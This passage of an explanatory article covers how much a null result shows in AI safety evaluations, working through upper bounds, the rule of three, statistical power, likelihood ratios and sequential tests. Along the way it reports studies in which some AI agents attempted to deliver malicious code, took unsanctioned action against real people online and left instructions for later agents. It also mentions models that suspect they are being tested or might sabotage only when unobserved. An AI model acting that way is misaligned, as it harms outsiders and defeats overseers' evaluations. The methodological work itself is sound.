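# How much a null result shows at pilot scale and at full scale in AI safety evaluation

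## What pilot runs, full-scale runs and null results are

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for a dangerous ability or a harmful behaviour, usually by giving the system tasks and scoring what it does. When evaluators find nothing, they have a null result. Suppose one team gives an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) ten tasks that it could sabotage, and a second team gives it a thousand. If neither team sees any sabotage, both can truthfully write "we observed no sabotage".

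The two results rule out very different sabotage rates. An agent that sabotages one task in twenty would get through ten tasks without an incident about 60 percent of the time, so the first team has learned little about whether it is dealing with such an agent. The same agent would practically never get through a thousand. Assuming the runs are independent, ten clean runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true sabotage rate as high as 26 percent. After a thousand clean runs, that upper limit falls to 0.3 percent.

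### Purpose, size and maturity

Medical researchers, who have argued about the word "pilot" for longer, define a pilot study mainly by its purpose. *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a study that carries out a future study, or part of one, on a smaller scale to find out whether the future study can be done, whether to proceed with it and, if so, how. Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues settled on this definition after consulting trial specialists through a survey, an open meeting and an international consensus meeting. Under this definition, size is only part of what would make the ten-run study a pilot and the thousand-run study full-scale.

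They also found the word used more loosely, for any small and often opportunistic trial of whether a treatment works. This use seems to be common. They read in full a random 30 of 150 recent papers with "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title, and only 10 fitted their framework, though some of the others may have been preparing for something other than a randomised trial.

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, apply the strict sense to machine learning systems that researchers deploy with partners such as charities and government agencies. A pilot tests whether a deployment is feasible and reveals practical obstacles before a larger evaluation. The team can change its plans partway through and need not commit to a rigid list of outcomes. This flexibility helps the team iterate quickly, but Wilder and Zhou think it also usually makes pilot data a poor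 basis for conclusions about effectiveness.

In the strict sense, a pilot run is a small early run done mainly to test whether the study works and to plan a larger one. A full-scale run has a fixed design and a sample size chosen to answer the study's question. These definitions combine purpose, size and maturity, but in practice a run often fits one definition in some of these respects and the other in the rest. Purpose is whether the team wants to check the setup (that the tools work and the scorer recognises sabotage) or to answer the question about the model. Size is the number of independent observations. Maturity is whether the team had fixed its prompts, scoring and analysis before it saw any results.

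Maturity is the hardest of these for a reader to see. It is similar to the distinction in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), guidelines from the COSEAL research network, between exploratory research, which looks for questions without a set hypothesis, and confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that trying one more configuration of an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers keep refining their prompts in response to what the model does, and it becomes hard to say where the piloting stopped and the test began. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection. For AI agents, the commitment should cover the exact model version, the verbatim prompts and the rule for handling refused or malformed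 answers, and researchers should also disclose how many prompt variants they tried.

A large run can still be exploratory. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked whether a setup that yields a false finding on one language model still yields it on the next model released. The phase they call their pilot covered 14 models from four providers, with 11 configurations and two tasks. They then registered their plan and ran the confirmatory test on a single model, the first eligible one released afterwards. Of the seven configurations that had produced the false finding on the previous model, six did not produce it on the new one. The confirmatory run was much smaller than the pilot, but it had the advantage that nobody could have tuned a prompt to a model that did not yet exist.

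*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is the opposite case, a small confirmatory study. It tested how often an automated evaluation procedure admits a signal where there is none, and found no false admissions in 20 components. At 95 percent confidence, the false-admission rate is therefore at most 13.9 percent. The procedure passed because this was below the 20 percent tolerance set beforehand. Twenty observations were enough because that tolerance was loose; with a tolerance of 1 percent, the same design would have needed 299 observations with no false admissions.

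### Zero events and no significant difference

The phrase "null result" covers two findings that need different mathematics.

One kind of null result is zero events in a single group, where evaluators count the runs in which the behaviour occurred and find none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They report, "We find no instances of research sabotage". An automated grader had flagged some runs, but human reviewers read a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm. Souly and colleagues call the result "initial evidence" and warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being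 caught. The quoted sentence doesn't include the number of runs, so a reader can't work out from it alone how much sabotage the result excludes.

Reporting the number of runs makes a null result more useful, although it does not settle what the result means. In later work at the same institute, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider who had no part in the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, so the test could detect the behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs, nor did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 500. If all the runs were independent (a generous assumption, since each scenario was repeated three or five times), these results would put upper limits on the true rates in such scenarios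 of about 1 percent for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that its rate could rise where attacking is easier. The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

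The other kind of null result is the absence of a significant difference between two groups, such as two models, or people working with and without an AI system's help. Both groups may have plenty of events, but the gap between them is small enough that chance could explain it. In the same experiment, for example, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in one of 300 runs (0.3 percent) and Opus 5.5 in none of 300, which is not a significant difference by any standard test. This doesn't show that the two models are equally safe, because the results are also consistent with either being several times worse than the other.

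Interpreting a zero requires the number of independent trials and a confidence level, while interpreting a non-significant difference also requires knowing how common the behaviour is in each group and how large a gap would matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates the difference with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that complies with 1 percent of such requests would give no harmful answers across the whole set only about 0.5 percent of the time, so zero harmful answers is strong evidence against a rate that high. But if researchers used the same 520 prompts to compare that model with one whose rate was half as high, they would detect the difference only 22.6 percent of the time.

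### Trial unit, confidence interval, upper bound, power and likelihood ratio

The *trial unit* is whatever counts as one independent observation: a prompt, an agent run or a human participant. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, shaping each by the answer to the last, has run only one trial. The choice of unit can change the headline number even when the system is unchanged. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* counted its null result as 0 of 20 components and also, using a finer unit, as 0 of 54. The finer count lowers the ceiling from 13.9 to 5.4 percent, but the paper reported it only as description and based its verdict on the 20 components.

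A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true rate or effect that are compatible with the data. Five sabotaged tasks in a hundred give a 95 percent interval from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. Here, 95 percent means that if many teams repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. When only the top of the range matters, as it does after zero events, statisticians report an *upper bound*, the highest rate or effect compatible with the data at the stated confidence. Zero harmful answers to 520 independent prompts give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent, or roughly one in 174.

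*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. A study with 80 percent power to detect a doubling of the sabotage rate will miss a real doubling one time in five. The same study has much less power to detect a 10 percent increase, so calling a study "well powered" means little without stating the effect size.

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the danger is present, divided by its probability if the danger is absent. Suppose a dangerous agent sabotages one task in a hundred and a safe one never does. Ten clean runs have a probability of 0.90 with the dangerous agent and 1 with the safe one, so the ratio is 0.90, and anyone who was worried before the test should be almost as worried after it. For a thousand clean runs, the ratio is about 0.00004. That nearly rules out this particular danger, but it is much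 weaker evidence against an agent that sabotages one task in ten thousand.

### Why null results carry more weight in safety work

In most research, a null result is a disappointment. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 replication project in psychology, in which 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36 percent of the replications did. Safeguards such as significance thresholds and preregistration are meant mainly to stop researchers from claiming effects that do not exist. When a study is too small, the researcher is usually the one who loses out, because there is no finding to publish and few people would act on the null result.

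People treat a null result in a safety evaluation as good news and act on it. Kaur describes how AI companies score a model's answers to adversarial prompts and cite the results, in press releases and new models' system cards, as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Regulators have begun to rely on the same evaluations. A study too small to detect a danger therefore tends to give the result the developer hoped for, even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, an agent that sabotages one task in a hundred passes a ten-run test 90 percent of the time.

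Kaur compares AI evaluations to early drug approval, when regulators took a small trial that found no harm as a sign that the drug was safe. This led to disasters, including thalidomide, that prompted the modern requirement for preregistered trials with adequate power. People in medicine still valued trials, but they decided that a trial supports a claim in proportion to its power. Kaur proposes the same standard for AI evaluations.

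Immaturity also becomes harder to judge. Researchers can adjust a study until an effect disappears, though the usual worry is that they will adjust it until one appears. Vaccaro ran an experiment on anchoring (the pull of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate) under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Someone who wanted to report no anchoring could have found a combination that looked reasonable and showed none. A safety team that keeps revising its prompts and scorer until the evaluation stops flagging problems could also produce a null result this way without noticing.

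Adjusting a test to make the behaviour appear, however, can strengthen a null result. In the sabotage tests of Souly and colleagues, a second AI model played the evaluator. In the main scenarios it was told to look for misalignment, and it could roll the conversation back and try another approach when the model under test refused or suspected a test. If such a search could have found sabotage but didn't, that should be stronger evidence against sabotage than a clean pass through a fixed list of prompts of the same length. The label "exploratory" covers both kinds of adjustment, so a reader also needs to know whether the team was trying to make the behaviour appear or go away.

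## What zero failures in a given number of runs shows

### From a clean result to an upper bound

Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of failing on each run, where a failure is whatever the evaluators are looking for, such as sabotage. The probability of no failure in one run is 1 − p, so if the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n.

An agent that fails on 10 percent of runs would get through ten runs cleanly about 35 percent of the time, so ten clean runs are no reason to rule that agent out. At a failure rate of 20 percent the chance drops to 11 percent, and at 30 percent it drops to 3 percent. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance is 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

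p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this comes to 25.9 percent, which is the 26 percent quoted earlier, before rounding.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) retells one of their examples, a series of 167 patients without a single event. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the true risk in that case. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event with a procedure, provided that they have data on more than 30 patients.

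| Runs, all clean | Exact 95 percent upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 percent | 30.0 percent |
| 20 | 13.9 percent | 15.0 percent |
| 520 | 0.57 percent | 0.58 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.30 percent | 0.30 percent |

The rule of three always errs on the cautious side, and by 520 runs the error is too small to matter.

Doubling the number of clean runs roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate, whereas halving the margin of error around an average takes four times as many observations. Ruling out rare failures still takes many runs. The bound falls below 1 percent after about 300 clean runs, below 0.1 percent after about 3,000, and below 0.01 percent after about 30,000.

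The bound is a ceiling, not an estimate. Ten clean runs can't exclude a rate of 26 percent, but they don't suggest that the rate is near it. The formula's assumptions also need to be checked separately, because n overstates the evidence if the prompts resemble each other or the evaluators tried only weakly to draw the behaviour out. The bound covers only the kind of task that the evaluators tested. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a limited set of tests can support a guarantee about a family of tasks, and find that the number of tests needed depends on a measure of spread among the environments where the model has to work.

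### Ten affected runs in 122

*Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, supplies real rates to put into the formula. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, a pooled rate of 8.2 percent. At that rate, the chance that a ten-run pilot would miss the behaviour entirely is (1 − 10/122)^10, or about 43 percent. A team would have needed 36 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

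Pooling across models is a simplification. Nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 were affected (21 percent), compared with one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. At those rates, a set of ten runs would contain no affected runs about 10 percent of the time for Mythos 5 and about 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the other five models are treated as one, the upper bound on their rate is 6.6 percent, so their results don't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

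The 43 percent is also a rough estimate. Ten events in 122 runs are compatible with a pooled rate of about 4 to 15 percent, so the chance of ten runs without an event could be anywhere from about 21 to 66 percent. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### False certification and the likelihood ratio

The same expression, (1 − p)^n, gives the probability of false certification, meaning that a system with an unacceptable failure rate produces a clean result. This probability depends heavily on which rate is considered unacceptable. Kaur calculates it for eight public test suites. If 1 percent is unacceptable, 299 independent prompts keep the probability of false certification below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If 0.1 percent is unacceptable, the requirement rises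 to 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite. A model that fails at that rate would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, 73 percent of the time, and all 520 prompts of AdvBench 59 percent of the time.

These figures follow from the suites' sizes and the harm rates Kaur assumed. They don't show how often any particular model fails.

The probability of false certification depends only on the dangerous system, while the likelihood ratio also depends on how often an acceptable system would produce a clean result. The earlier example compared an agent that sabotages 1 percent of its tasks with one that never does. If evaluators would accept a sabotage rate of 0.1 percent instead of zero, the ratio for n clean runs is (0.99/0.999)^n.

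| Runs, all clean | Probability if the rate is 1 percent | Probability if the rate is 0.1 percent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 percent | 99.0 percent | 0.91 |
| 20 | 81.8 percent | 98.0 percent | 0.83 |
| 520 | 0.5 percent | 59.4 percent | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 36.8 percent | 0.0001 |

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely gives the dangerous one a 50 percent probability. That probability falls to 48 percent after ten clean runs and to about 0.01 percent after a thousand.

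A thousand clean runs show much less when the failure rates being compared are close together, such as 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. A clean result is 0.61 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it would reduce someone's confidence in the higher rate from 50 percent to 38 percent. Whether a clean result is strong or weak evidence therefore depends on which two rates it is meant to tell apart.

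The third column of the table also shows that an agent with the acceptable failure rate of 0.1 percent has only a 37 percent chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure. A team that required zero failures in a thousand runs would therefore reject an acceptable agent more often than not.

### When a clean result outweighs one failure

Kaur argues that whether one observed failure counts for more than any number of clean runs depends on how common the failure is thought to be. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate and one half as high, by calculating the likelihood ratio for the same 520 prompts, once with no failures and once with exactly one. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher.

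| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent against 0.5 percent | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 percent against 0.1 percent | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 percent against 0.05 percent | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 percent against 0.005 percent | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the bottom row, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower failure rate by about 3 percent, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. In the second row, the clean result is stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.2 for a single failure. Kaur derives the point at which the two results are equally strong. When the lower rate is half the higher one, this occurs at a higher rate of approximately ln 2 divided by n, which is 0.133 percent for 520 prompts. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only when the higher rate is above that value.

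"Outweighs" here compares only how far each result moves the odds, regardless of direction. In the top row, both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1 percent of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. Kaur acknowledges this, and it applies at every rate above about 0.27 percent. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only between 0.133 and 0.27 percent. Kaur's most quotable figure, that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm at a 1 percent harm rate, comes from the range where both results favour the lower rate.

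The crossing point falls as the number of runs increases, from about 7 percent for ten runs to about 0.07 percent for a thousand. So for nearly any failure rate that a safety team would worry about, a ten-run pilot with no failures is weaker evidence than a single failure would have been.

Some safety questions are about whether a model can do something at all, rather than how often it does it. For example, one reproduced success nearly settles whether a model can write working malicious code, unless the scorer was wrong. If the scorer wrongly reports a success 5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 20. No number of clean runs is comparably strong evidence that the model can't do it, since a model that can do something only rarely looks almost the same as one that can't. Kaur warns against comparing this ratio of 20 with the ratio for a clean benchmark, which answers a different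 question. The comparison makes single failures look like much stronger evidence about rates than they are.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, and claims no new mathematics. The formulas reproduce its figures for false certification, the likelihood ratios and the crossing point, but they can't confirm that it chose the right hypotheses to compare. Comparing a rate with half that rate is a demanding test, and a clean result would look stronger at every sample size if the alternative were a much safer model.

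### Why the usual standard error fails at zero

Evaluators usually calculate error bars on a benchmark score from the standard error. If a fraction q of N runs failed, the standard error is the square root of q(1 − q)/N, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of q. When no runs failed, q and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is exactly 0 percent with no uncertainty, whether there were ten runs or a thousand.

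The usual confidence interval has zero width when no runs fail, and it can still include impossible values when one does. One failure in ten runs gives an interval from −9 to 29 percent, although a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both defects in real results from a 20-question benchmark of how well models use tools. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor description when there are few observations or when rates are near 0 or 100 percent.

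Bowyer and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 sets of results from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed badly. It doesn't help when there are no failures, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros.

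The drop from 95 to 92.5 percent comes from simulations that drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Most safety failures have rates near zero, where the problem is considerably worse. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent and a team does 100 runs. About 37 percent of the time, the team will see no failures and report an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. Overall, the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true rate only about 63 percent of the time.

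Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate at which the observed result would not be surprising, using a standard error calculated at that candidate rate rather than at the observed rate. To calculate a Bayesian interval, one starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the range that contains 95 percent of the updated probability. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson, or "exact", interval unnecessarily wide.

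| Method | Top of the interval, 0 of 10 | Top of the interval, 0 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Wilson | 27.8 percent | 0.38 percent |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 28.5 percent | 0.37 percent |
| Clopper-Pearson | 30.8 percent | 0.37 percent |

The Clopper-Pearson figures are higher than the 25.9 and 0.30 percent given earlier because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. The earlier one-sided bounds allow the full 5 percent chance of error at the upper end. The one-sided bound is the natural choice when there are no failures, since a lower limit is unnecessary, but a report has to state which bound it uses.

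For that purpose the exact method seems preferable, despite its width. The one-sided Wilson bound for ten clean runs would be 21.3 percent, but an agent with a failure rate just above that would get through ten runs cleanly 9 percent of the time, not 5. Wilson intervals are narrower because they are right about 95 percent of the time *on average* across rates, and someone certifying a system would rather have a guarantee that holds whatever the true rate is. By a thousand runs, though, the choice among the three methods hardly matters, and all of them are far better than an interval of zero width.

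### Using the bound in further calculations

Upper bounds also mislead when people use them as estimates in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three becomes increasingly pessimistic as bounds are combined. Suppose an attack succeeds only if an agent attempts it and a monitor then misses it, and neither has happened in its own set of 100 independent trials. The rule gives an upper bound of 3 percent for each, and multiplying them gives 0.09 percent. But if both rates were 3 percent, the chance of seeing no events in either set would be only about 0.25 percent, so the data are much stronger evidence against that combination than the 95 percent label implies. Requiring at least a 5 percent chance of no events in both sets together gives an upper bound of about 0.02 percent on the attack's success rate, a quarter as high.

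Comparing one model's upper bound with another's observed failure rate can also mislead, because the two are different kinds of quantity. If one model has no failures in 20 runs and another has two in 100, the first model's upper bound is 14 percent and the second's observed rate is 2 percent. Comparing those figures would make the model with no failures look seven times worse.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly against deliberate caution, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends starting from a prior (a distribution of belief about the rate before the test) that reflects what people already know, then using the whole updated distribution in any decision. Using a prior that tries to assume nothing doesn't avoid the need to choose, because there are several such priors and they give different results. After a thousand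 clean runs, the expected failure rate is about 0.1 percent if the prior treats all rates as equally likely, and about 0.05 percent with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

With an informative prior, too, a clean full-scale run lowers the expected failure rate much more than a clean pilot does. If experience with similar agents suggests a failure rate of around 1 percent, and that experience counts as about 100 earlier runs, ten clean runs lower the expected rate from 1 to 0.91 percent, while a thousand clean runs lower it to 0.09 percent.

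In AI safety, experience with earlier models may not apply to new ones. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A prior based on those models would have made the behaviour in its 122 runs seem less likely than it was. An upper bound at least does not depend on how closely anyone thinks a new model resembles an old one. Reporting the bound as evidence, and keeping it out of later calculations unless the method allows for it, meets most of these objections.

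### Testing whether a dangerous capability is absent

Significance tests usually start by assuming there is no effect, and small studies tend not to provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the site of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead assume that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least as often as some safety threshold, p0. Evaluators can claim that the true rate is below p0 only if the results would be improbable at a rate of p0 or higher.

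If the model succeeded k times in n trials, the test calculates the chance of k or fewer successes if the true success rate were exactly the threshold, p0. The claim that the rate is below p0 passes if this chance is 5 percent or less. When k is zero, the chance is (1 − p0)^n, so the claim passes exactly when the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is no higher than p0. A ten-trial pilot therefore cannot pass at a threshold of 1 percent.

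Requiring a perfect record fails many acceptable models, and the test can reduce this problem by allowing some successes. At a threshold of 1 percent, evaluators can pass a model that has no successes in 299 trials, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628. Each plan wrongly passes a model with a 1 percent rate no more than 5 percent of the time. But a model with a rate of 0.1 percent passes the first plan only 74 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the second and 97 percent for the third. The extra trials increase the test's power, which here is the probability that a sufficiently safe model passes.

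Evaluators must choose one of these plans in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees a success, and extends the test to 473, then 628, then 773 trials (where the test allows three successes), stopping as soon as the model passes. Each test on its own has an error rate of 5 percent, but a model with a 1 percent success rate would pass at one of the four stages about 11 percent of the time. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) shows the same problem in comparisons between systems. In 10,000 simulations with no real difference, checking an ordinary 95 percent interval after every batch and stopping when it excluded zero gave a false positive 16.4 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for a single planned check. A method designed for repeated checking gave no false positives in the same number of simulations. By the rule of three, this null result puts the method's error rate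 below 0.03 percent under those conditions.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test to check results as they come in. After every trial, evaluators update the likelihood ratio between a dangerous rate and a safe one, and they stop when it strongly favours either. Because the stopping rule is part of the design, frequent checking doesn't inflate the error rate.

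A sequential test could take 1 percent as the dangerous rate and 0.1 percent as the safe one, and stop when the results are 20 times more likely under one rate than under the other. Each trial without a success at the dangerous task multiplies the odds in favour of safety by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides them by ten. A model with no successes passes after 332 trials. One success delays passing by about 250 trials, and a model that succeeds twice within the first 179 fails the test. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes about 98 percent of the time. The test takes roughly 420 trials on average for such a model, about a third fewer than the 628 needed by the fixed plan with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

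The method saves trials on average, but a safe model may by chance need more trials than under the fixed plan. A small pilot still can't pass a model, because in this example passing takes at least 332 trials, even with no failures. A dangerous model can fail much sooner, which can end an expensive evaluation early.

Testing for several capabilities at once raises the number of clean trials needed. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten independent dangerous capabilities, and each test has a 5 percent error rate, there is a 40 percent chance that it wrongly passes at least one test. The paper adapts two standard corrections, Bonferroni and Simes. Bonferroni, the simpler and stricter of the two, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 percent, each test would then need 528 clean trials instead of 299.

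According to the paper's abstract, these tests, applied to published data, show that several widely cited evaluations that reported finding no dangerous capability were statistically underpowered for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. This fits Kaur's finding that public test suites are large enough for common harms and much too small for rare ones. How serious the criticism is for any one evaluation depends on the threshold, which someone has to infer from the wording of the claim. Zero failures in 500 independent trials is enough to claim a failure rate below 1 percent, but claiming a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials.

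## What a non-significant difference between two groups shows

### How many observations a comparison needs

Suppose a developer believes that a new version of its model gives harmful answers to 0.5 percent of dangerous requests, half the old version's rate of 1 percent. To test this, evaluators send n prompts to each version and compare the two observed rates. Chance affects both rates, so comparing them takes many more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate.

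A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). With n observations in each group, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short of the cutoff half the time, so power would be 50 percent. For 80 percent power, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the cutoff. Setting the true difference equal to 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size for each group:

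n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.000025. Dividing the first by the second gives 595, and multiplying by 6.183 gives 3,679 prompts per group, as Kaur reports. A two-sided test, which could also detect that the new version is worse, uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and requires 4,670 prompts per group.

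The same formula shows how the requirement changes with the rates:

| Rates compared | Prompts per group, one-sided, 80 percent power |
|---|---|
| 8 percent against 4 percent | 433 |
| 1 percent against 0.5 percent | 3,679 |
| 1 percent against 0.75 percent | about 17,200 |
| 0.1 percent against 0.05 percent | about 37,100 |
| 50 percent against 49.5 percent | about 123,600 |

Detecting a halving takes about ten times as many prompts when the baseline rate is ten times lower, because each prompt is a tenth as likely to produce an event. Smaller effects also take more prompts to detect. A fall from 1 to 0.75 percent is half as large as a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent and needs nearly five times as many. The last row has the same half-point gap as the second but needs 34 times as many prompts, because the variance, p(1 − p), is largest near 50 percent.

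With n fixed, evaluators can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the design would detect with the stated power. It equals about 2.5 standard errors for a one-sided test and 2.8 for a two-sided one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, reports the two-sided multiple beside each of its null results. If one model's harm rate is 1 percent, a comparison with 520 prompts per model has 80 percent power only if the other model's rate is at least about 3.2 percent. With ten runs per model, an exact test is more suitable than the formula, and the other model would have to fail about half the time for the comparison to have the same power. A pilot of that size can do little more than distinguish a nearly safe agent from a grossly unsafe one.

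### What existing test suites can detect

Kaur simulated this comparison, 1 percent against 0.5 percent, at the sizes of eight public test suites. The power figures below are Kaur's, and the likelihood ratios follow from them. Each ratio compares a new version that really is twice as safe with one that is no safer.

| Suite | Prompts | Power | Likelihood ratio of a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
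| XSTest | 250 | 14.9 percent | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7 percent | 0.86 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6 percent | 0.81 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3 percent | 0.43 |
| A suite of the required size | 3,679 | 80 percent | 0.21 |

A test on AdvBench would miss a real halving of the harm rate 77.4 percent of the time, and it would show no significant difference between two equally safe versions 95 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would still give the halving a 45 percent chance after a non-significant result. With 3,679 prompts, that chance would be 17 percent.

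The figures describe what suites of these sizes could detect at an assumed harm rate, and Kaur warns against reading them as a ranking of quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Power also depends heavily on the assumed rate. When the rate falls from 8 to 4 percent, half of the eight suites have adequate power, and at 1 percent none reaches 80 percent power. The same arithmetic applies to trials that compare people working with and without an AI system, which usually have far fewer observations.

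### Asking both models the same questions

Evaluators can often get more statistical power from the prompts they already have. When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can analyze the difference in score on each question instead of comparing two averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this advice from the statistics of other sciences to language model evaluation.

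If the models' scores on a question are A and B, the variance of the average difference is [Var(A) + Var(B)]/n for separate samples and [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]/n for paired ones. The covariance is positive when both models tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing then removes the variation that comes from drawing an easy or hard set of questions, since this affects both models alike.

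With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) In his hypothetical comparison of two models on 5,000 mathematics questions, each score has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the difference has a standard error of about 1.0 without pairing and 0.7 with it.

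For rare failures, how much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed depends on whether the same prompts draw harmful answers from both models. If every prompt that draws a harmful answer from the safer model also draws one from the other, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent takes roughly 1,230 prompts instead of 3,679. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, pairing reduces the number by almost nothing. Pairing requires no extra testing when the models have already answered the same prompts, so there is little reason to leave it out. But even in the best case, a comparison at these rates needs more than twice as many prompts as AdvBench contains.

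### A pilot that missed a real gap

Researchers seldom report a non-significant pilot and then run the same comparison at ten times the size. Pan and Pan (2026) did both in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, while studying a flaw in how people test a model's written reasoning.

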